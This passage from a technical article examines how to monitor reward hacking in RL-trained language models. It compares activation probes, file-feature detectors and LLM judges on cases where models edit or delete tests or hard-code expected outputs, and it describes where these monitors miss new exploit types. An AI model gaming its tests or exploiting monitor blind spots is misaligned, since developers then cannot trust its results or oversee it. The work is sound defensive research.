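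*hacktrace* probed the same Qwen3-8B that its GRPO runs start from, so the difference between hacks and honest answers was linearly decodable before that RL. But Qwen3-8B's developers had already trained it further after pretraining, and *hacktrace* did not probe the purely pretrained version. The signal could therefore have come from pretraining or from that later training.

A related detector, fitted before GRPO, also recognised hacks that models wrote during GRPO. Its AUROC was 0.989 when the starting model read 3,463 solutions from nine sets of GRPO runs. A shared-text comparison would also need the detector's score when an RL-trained model reads the same solutions.

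The training labels determine which hacks such a monitor will miss. A model may tamper with the tests and still fail them, for example because its edit breaks the file. *hacktrace* trained the same detector twice, first with all attempted shortcuts as positives and then with only those that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. On problems with editable tests, the first version ranked attempts above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.962. The second scored 0.303, so it usually ranked attempts below honest answers, apparently because its training data labelled failed hacks as negatives.

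In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) also kept the opportunity to hack constant. They studied Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests are corrupted so that an honest solution cannot pass. The model hacked in 42 of 103 attempts. Another language model marked sentences in Qwen's written reasoning that planned a hack and sentences that declined one. The probe's direction is the difference between an average "hack" direction and an average "decline" direction. Since the tests are corrupted in every attempt, the probe can't succeed by detecting the corruption.

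Other differences can remain when the cue is fixed. In these attempts, the model tends to decline a hack shortly before it gives up and submits its failing solution. Meek and colleagues therefore fitted a separate direction for closeness to the next action, and its cosine with the hack probe was −0.24. The hack probe therefore partly tracks whether the model is about to finish. The judge's hack labels were also imperfect, matching human labels with an F1 of 0.784 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are correct). Because the team probed only the finished model, the hack probe's direction could have come from pretraining, RL or any stage between them.

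Using identical prompts does not help if one model wrote the hacks and another wrote the honest answers. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, then gave both versions the same prompts. For each token, it compressed the activations with a sparse autoencoder and fitted a logistic regression to predict which version had written the text. An honest answer from the hack-trained version was therefore labeled a hack.

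The later evaluation is better, because it compares the monitor's verdict on each answer with GPT-4o's. It also includes versions fine-tuned on mixtures of both kinds of data, which the classifier had never seen. The F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. But F1 can be high for a poor monitor when most answers are hacks:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If GPT-4o judged 80% of a model's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The false-positive rate on honest answers from the hack-trained versions would be more informative than F1.

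The fine-tuning used example answers and no RL, and the method has no probe for the model before fine-tuning. Even a perfect score would not show whether fine-tuning created the signal or it was already in the model, nor would it show what RL does.

### How many alarms are real

Recall and the false-positive rate describe how a probe treats hacks and honest answers separately. The share of its alarms that are real, called precision, also depends on how often the model hacks:

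precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of answers that are hacks, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate.

If a model hacks once in every thousand answers, most alarms from a probe with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate will be false. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are hacks, and the probe flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

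The same probe would look far better on a dataset made for studying hacking. If a fifth of the answers are hacks, as in *hacktrace*, about 96% of the alarms are real. Both figures are correct, but a developer whose model rarely hacks should expect one closer to the earlier, lower figure.

If one in a thousand cases is a hack, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Reaching that rate requires a stricter cutoff, which also misses more hacks. The best detector in *hacktrace* that needs no further pass through the model combines activations with features of the finished files. It caught 99% of hacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 92% at 0.1%.

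An opportunity probe can help here as a filter. In the earlier example, only 5% of requests have a writable test file. If the hack detector runs only on those, it processes 4,900 honest answers per 100,000 requests instead of 99,900. It then raises 49 false alarms alongside 99 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms are correct. This assumes that the opportunity probe makes no mistakes and that the hack detector's false-positive rate is still 1% among writable prompts, where honest answers may be harder to recognise.

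Whether 9% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. It is good enough for an automatic second check, which takes little compute because it runs on only about 1% of answers, but it is too low for stopping users' jobs, since false alarms would stop 999 of them.

Meek and colleagues used a gentler response. They limited how far each activation could go in the hacking direction, so nothing changed unless the probe's score passed a threshold. In 60 attempts at impossible tasks, one such limit cut hacking from 27% to 3%. Success on the ordinary versions of the tasks was 77% with the limit and 75% without it, so false alarms from a monitor like this evidently do little damage. Adding written rules against hacking to the prompt was about as effective, cutting the rate to 2%.

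### Choosing a cutoff and keeping it valid

For deployment, the steps are as follows.

1. Collect honest answers from the kind of traffic the monitor will see, and place the cutoff so that it flags an affordable share of them.
2. Measure recall at that cutoff on known hacks, separately for each type of exploit.
3. Leave some types of exploit out of the fitting data and measure recall on those too.
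4. Repeat the first three steps after each stage of RL, and refit the probe if recall has fallen too far.
5. Run text monitors on the same answers with the same computing budget.

Setting the cutoff for a target false positive rate takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer has 500 honest answers and places the cutoff just below the fifth-highest score, aiming for 1% false positives. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. With 10,000 answers and the cutoff just below the 100th-highest score, the range is about 0.8% to 1.2%. The estimate is less precise if many of the answers are to the same few problems, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

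If hacks are rare, a developer can set the monitor's cutoff using unlabelled traffic instead of honest traffic. At one hack per thousand answers, flagging the top-scoring 1% of all answers gives nearly the same cutoff as flagging the top 1% of honest answers. If a fifth of the answers are hacks, the same rule catches only 5% of the hacks even when every flagged answer is one. Hacks can be this common late in an RL run on an exploitable reward, so the developer then needs labelled honest answers to set the cutoff.

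Answer length can also affect the false-alarm rate. Meek and colleagues found that the highest score in the last stretch of reasoning predicted a hack in the model's next edit better than the average score did. Using the maximum keeps a brief spike from being averaged away, but it also gives a long answer more chances to cross the cutoff by accident. If each token of honest text independently had a one in 100,000 chance of crossing it, a 600-token answer would raise a false alarm 0.6% of the time, and an 80,000-token answer 55% of the time. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the real difference is smaller. The attempts that Meek and colleagues studied reached roughly 80,000 tokens, while each turn in *hacktrace* had at most 600, so the cutoff has to be set using honest answers of realistic length.

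Recalibration matters because RL can shift scores past a fixed cutoff while AUROC stays high, as Bottman and Oblomkov found. In the base-rate example, if honest scores follow a bell curve and RL raises them all by one standard deviation, the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 9% and precision drops from 9% to about 1%. The developer would notice the extra alarms but couldn't tell from their number alone whether the model had started hacking more. The developer can find out by scoring fresh honest answers from the new checkpoint.

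If the probe no longer ranks hacks above honest answers, a new cutoff won't help. The probe needs refitting, preferably on examples from the task it monitors. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that after RL, refitted probes for the task's domain outperformed general deception probes. This comparison doesn't show how readable either signal was before RL. To learn whether RL added a signal, the researcher would still have to fit the same domain probe on the starting model. Any probe whose score was used in training needs fresh validation on the resulting model.

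### Comparing probes with text monitors

A probe needs access to the model's activations, so it should offer something that a monitor reading only the output can't. *hacktrace* compares the two kinds of monitor on the same attempts. The table gives the average AUROC within problems, recall at 1% false positives, and the time each monitor adds.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, all problems | Recall, editable tests | Added time |
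|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 linear probes | 0.974 | 93% | 77% | 3.8 ms |
| Average of the eight highest token scores | 0.987 | 92% | 71% | 3.2 ms |
| Probe after an added honesty question | 0.993 | 91% | 78% | 30.8 ms |
| 22 features of the finished files | 0.985 | 75% | 93% | 1.2 ms |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.953 | 83% | 66% | 0.75 ms |
| Qwen3-8B as an untrained judge | 0.785 | 68% | 6% | 35.7 ms |
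| Activations and file features combined | 0.997 | 99% | 98% | 8.4 ms |

The second monitor gives every token a linear score and averages the eight highest. The third, from Taufeeque and colleagues, shows the model its finished files, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the answer "Yes", and probes the last token. The file features record things like deleted test cases and expected outputs copied into the solution.

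AUROC is a poor guide to these monitors' recall. The top-eight monitor and the file features have nearly equal AUROCs, 0.987 and 0.985, but over all problems the top-eight monitor catches 92% of hacks and the file features catch 75%. On problems with editable tests, the file features catch 93% and the top-eight monitor catches 71%. Evidently they miss different hacks, which would explain why the combination beats every monitor in the table.

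Activations did add something to text, though the text monitors might do better or worse in other settings. GPT-5.4 had a comparison of the original and final test files when it assigned the labels, and 15 of the 22 file features come from the same comparison, which probably helps the file features. Where the tests were read-only, 93% of the shortcut solutions had a comment that named the shortcut, which helps anything that reads the text, including a probe. Where the tests were editable, hacks tended to be shorter, and a rule that treats shorter final turns as more suspicious would have an AUROC of 0.784.

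On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the file features alone did best. Nearly all of this model's shortcuts were edits to the tests. The file features had an AUROC of 0.995, the top-eight monitor 0.920, and the combination 0.987, so adding activations made the result slightly worse. Simply checking whether the test file had changed gave 0.942. A developer who expects only this exploit has little reason to read activations. (The study did not compare Llama checkpoints, so it has no bearing on where that model's signal came from.)

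Probes can also be used earlier than the file features, which need a finished file. The top-eight monitor had an AUROC of 0.917 halfway through the final turn and 0.949 at three-quarters. But *hacktrace* compared these early scores with another probe, not with a text classifier reading the same unfinished code. Such a classifier might also have caught many of the hacks.

The judge in the table is a small model that wasn't trained for this task. It recognised hard-coded answers almost perfectly where the tests were read-only, with an AUROC of 0.995, but scored only 0.672 where the model being judged could edit the tests. Commercial models can make stronger judges. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six of them 5,021 answers and tool-use transcripts from six public collections. The best had a pooled AUROC of 0.962, which isn't directly comparable with the figures in the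 table because the data are different.

At the same cutoff of 0.5, the six judges' false-positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. At one hack per thousand, about 96% of the 2.2% judge's alarms would be false even if it caught every hack. A judge's cutoff therefore needs to be set on honest traffic, as a probe's does.

A judge's recall can also depend heavily on where the transcripts come from. For the four strongest judges that covered all six collections, recall was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two collections of multi-turn tool use than on the rest. Those two collections also differ from the others in task, length and type of hack, so Quan and colleagues do not attribute the drop to tool use itself. Their study includes no activation probes, so it can't show whether a probe would have done better on these transcripts, or when any internal signal arose.

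A fair comparison also tests the judge on more than one input format. Removing the monitored model's reasoning from the transcript raised one small judge's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered a stronger judge's from 0.977 to 0.950. Testing only one format could therefore make either judge look worse than it is.

In *hacktrace*, the judge takes about 11 times as long as the top-eight monitor, so in the time needed to run that monitor on every answer, the judge could check a random 9% of them. It is usually better to use the probe to select which answers the judge checks. In the base-rate example, the probe flags 1.1% of answers, and running a 35.7 ms judge on only those adds about 0.4 ms per answer on average. The number of false alarms the judge then removes has to be measured, since it may wrongly flag some of the same honest answers as the probe.

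### New exploits and new prompts

A monitor that works on familiar hacks can fail on a new kind. *hacktrace* fitted several detectors only on attempts with editable tests, where 98% of the hacks in the test set changed the test file. It then evaluated them on problems with read-only tests, where the model could cheat only in its solution, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
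|---|---|---|
| Learned weighting of tokens | 0.990 | 0.671 |
| Average of the eight highest token scores | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Average over tokens | 0.963 | 0.785 |
| Last token | 0.962 | 0.592 |

The detector with the highest AUROC on familiar hacks fell to 0.671 on unfamiliar ones, while the runner-up lost very little. A developer who compared the detectors only on familiar hacks would have picked the wrong one. After *hacktrace* added read-only attempts to the fitting data, every detector reached at least 0.995 on new read-only problems. For a monitor, collecting examples of each known exploit may therefore matter more than the design of the probe. The held-out test gives an idea of how well a probe would detect exploits that nobody has collected.

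*hacktrace* also changed the prompts while keeping the same detectors and cutoffs. With read-only tests, removing the sentences that permitted shortcuts reduced the hacking rate from 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" made little difference (19.5% without the phrase, 16.3% with it), so the chance to edit the tests seems to have been enough to lead to hacking.

The cutoff that gave 1% false positives over all the original data produced different error rates in the two settings. With editable tests, the top-eight monitor flagged 3.0% of honest answers and caught 82% of hacks. At those rates, if one answer in a thousand were a hack, fewer than 3% of alarms would be real. With read-only tests, the monitor flagged 0.1% of honest answers and caught 27 of 37 hacks (73%). With so few examples, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%, and the range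 could be wider because the hacks came from only ten problems.

Using one cutoff for two kinds of task whose honest answers score differently is a more likely cause of the 3.0% than the new wording. With editable tests, honest answers scored within 0.1 standard deviations of where they had before, so the wording probably wasn't the cause. The 1% was an average over both kinds of task, and a developer can avoid the problem by setting a separate cutoff for each.

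Honest traffic should also include requests that have nothing to do with tests, because a direction found on hacks may not be specific to hacking. In *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations during LLM Evaluations*, Bergen and colleagues (2026) steered the model towards hacking while it wrote stories about someone taking a test. Meek and colleagues used a similar design with six stories in which a character faces an awkward question, such as whether a stereo was broken before he posted it. Without steering, the character lied in 33% of 120 stories. Adding the hacking direction at the highest strength raised the rate to 56%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered it to 27%.

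Steering shows that the direction affects lying in fiction. This doesn't establish that the probe's score rises whenever a character lies, but it is a reason to check. A monitor fitted only on code might flag a model for writing a dishonest character's dialogue, even though the model is doing what the user asked.
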